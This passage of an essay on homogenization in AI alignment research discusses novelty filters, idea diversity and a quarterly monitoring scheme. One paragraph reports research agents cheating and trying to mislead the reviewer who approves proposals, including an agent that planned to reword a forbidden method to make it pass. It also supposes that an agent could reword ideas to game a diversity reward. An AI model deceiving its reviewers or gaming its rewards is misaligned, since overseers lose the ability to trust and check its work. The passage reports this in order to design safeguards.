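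The novelty score of the winning method rose from 39 to 64 for sycophancy and from 42 to 66 for power seeking. The human ideas scored 36 and 41. However, scores in the sixties are roughly what a filter set at 60 should produce. With unlimited attempts, a proposal can also pass because of the judge's errors. Suppose a proposal deserves a 50 and the judge's ratings vary around 50 with a standard deviation of 8. One attempt has about an 11% chance of scoring above 60, but ten independent attempts have a 67% chance of producing at least one such score.

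Higher novelty scores did not consistently lead to better methods. On the benchmarks the agents were optimizing, the novel method beat the ordinary one for sycophancy and matched it for power seeking. In behavioral audits, the novel method was much safer for power seeking but worse for sycophancy, where it was barely better than the untrained model. Chance could explain some of this, since there was only one filtered run per fault, but someone watching the novelty score would have reported nearly the same success for both faults.

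Supplying varied ideas didn't reliably help either. Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers who had worked on AI safety for 2.5 years on average. They ran 30 teams that each started from one of these ideas and 30 that chose their own direction. The two groups performed about equally well. Giving five agents five different ideas increased variety only briefly, so a laboratory that reported how many starting points it had assigned would have described variety that soon disappeared.

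Agents may also disguise what they are doing. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and eight of these involved trying to mislead the reviewer who approved proposals. One agent planned to make a forbidden method look acceptable by varying its wording. An agent rewarded for diversity could similarly reword one idea to make it look like several different ideas.

Changes in wording can also raise false alarms. Baumann and colleagues found that papers became 6.5% more similar after they were rewritten to suit an AI reviewer. They measured similarity from abstracts and introductions, so the ideas may not have converged. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (2026) reports that in programming, AI assistants seem to be standardizing the style and details of code while people's broader approaches to problems remain diverse. Measures of topics and methods therefore need to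 be based on what a study does, and someone should check a sample by hand.

The best protection is to keep the indicators out of training and rewards, and some of the material secret. Chen and colleagues stored their benchmarks in an account that the agents couldn't read. A monitoring program could likewise publish its rules but withhold half of its probe set.

### Proposals for reporting and restoring diversity

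Jo and colleagues recommend that analysts reporting diversity justify which models and questions they include, try several reasonable baselines, and investigate any differences in the results. These steps are sensible and take little effort, but they may not settle the question. Jo and colleagues couldn't determine whether their 72 language models were independent or so similar that the data couldn't reveal the similarity.

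Rios-Sialer (2026), in *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs*, argues that diversity has no meaning until the people affected say which differences matter. The paper's experiment is about gender in a language model's love stories about nurses, but the principle also applies to lists of research methods. Each school of alignment research could help write the categories, though each would have a reason to split its own work into many of them.

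Other proposals aim to restore variety. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diversifying Personalized Research Ideation against AI-Induced Homogenization*, built a system that suggests research directions to a whole community. It writes five candidate ideas for each researcher and scores how well each one fits that person's skills, knowledge and room to grow. It then selects one idea per researcher, using

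fit − 0.2 × (similarity to the closest idea already selected).

An idea with a fit of 0.80 and a similarity of 0.70 scores 0.66. An idea with a slightly lower fit of 0.78 but a similarity of only 0.40 scores 0.70, so the system ranks it higher.

Giving each of 95 AI researchers their best-fitting idea produced an average similarity of 0.663 between each idea and its nearest neighbor. This rule reduced that to 0.608 and hardly changed the average fit. Selecting for diversity alone made the ideas fit noticeably worse. Using a stronger language model to write the candidates didn't solve the problem, because its ideas were more alike.

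The drop in similarity is partly built in, since the system reduces much the same quantity the researchers measured. More independent evidence comes from a blind comparison in which sixteen AI researchers more often preferred this system's sets of ideas to a simpler system's, for both breadth and quality. Nobody has tested whether the ideas lead to better research. The rule also favors work that people already have the skills to do, so it could help existing schools stay distinct but would be unlikely to revive one that had lost its members.

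Fazelpour and colleagues tested two changes to the AI adviser in their simulation. In the first, the AI recommended the practices of a randomly chosen agent from the top tenth, instead of always the best one. This helped only when the AI's decisions were largely separate from the rest. In the second, the AI tailored its advice to each agent. This helped under a wider range of conditions and, when agents used it sparingly, preserved variety or even increased it slightly. But the tailored adviser knew exactly how well every possible change would work, and a version that made errors performed slightly worse. In alignment research, nobody knows this much about the questions that matter most. The researchers also suggest limiting how often people consult an AI that gives everyone the same advice, which a laboratory could try without knowing the right answers.

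### A quarterly scheme

The following scheme combines these ideas. Its numbers are invented, and a real program would have to set its own. An organization independent of the large laboratories should probably run the scheme, so that the laboratories aren't grading themselves.

Before the first quarter, the organizers would do four things:

1. **Freeze the categories.** Each school helps to write a list of topics and methods, which then stays fixed for three years. If the organizers replace the model that sorts papers, the new one also re-sorts a sample of old papers.
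2. **Build a probe set.** It contains 80 pieces of research, 20 from each of four schools. Every quarter, raters from all four schools score a different 20, so nobody sees the same piece twice in a year.
3. **Set the thresholds.** One measure covers AI output (the evenness of methods within topics), one covers judgments (how differently the schools rate the probe set), and one covers people (each school's active members and students). The organizers simulate a field that isn't changing and choose thresholds that it would cross in 5% of quarters.
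4. **Record what would justify agreement.** Each school names results that would persuade it to give up its approach.

If the three measures are independent, at least one will cross its threshold by chance in 14% of quarters. The measures react at very different speeds, so waiting for two to cross together could delay a response by years. A single crossing should therefore be enough to start a response, provided the response takes few resources.

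| Trigger | Response | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|
| One measure crosses its threshold | Check for errors and changed prompts | A few days |
| The checks find no such cause | Reserve a tenth of agent runs and one place per panel for neglected approaches, for a year, and start the four tests | A little computing and raters' time |
| The tests find no good reason for the narrowing | Fund posts in the neglected school for two years | Several salaries |

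Suppose the evenness of methods drops from 0.60 to 0.44 in the fifth quarter, below its threshold of 0.50. The organizers run a fixed set of old prompts on the current agents and get the usual variety. They then learn that one laboratory has changed its standard prompt. The laboratory changes it back, and evenness recovers. Responding to the alarm has taken a few days' work.

In the ninth quarter, evenness drops to 0.45, and this time the old prompts give equally narrow results. The organizers reserve the agent runs and panel places immediately, because these cost little and the tests will take months. For the held-out test, they give the favored and neglected methods the same amount of compute.

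If the favored methods close 30% of the gap on new problems and the neglected ones 12%, with a standard error of four points each, the difference is more than three times its standard error. If the reference panel also comes to prefer the favored methods after seeing these results, the agreement looks justified. The organizers then release the reserved places at the end of the year and archive the neglected methods' papers, code and ratings in case someone needs them later.

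If the figures are 30% and 27% instead, the difference could easily be due to chance. If the reference panel's opinion also hasn't changed while ordinary raters have turned against the neglected methods, homogenization becomes the more likely explanation, and the organizers fund the posts. The grants end after two years unless a new review renews them, or sooner if one of the results the school named in advance appears.

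For fuzzy work without a held-out test, the organizers would have to rely on the other three tests, which may be inconclusive. They could then keep the measures that need few resources in place for another year, as long as the neglected school still has enough members to last that long.
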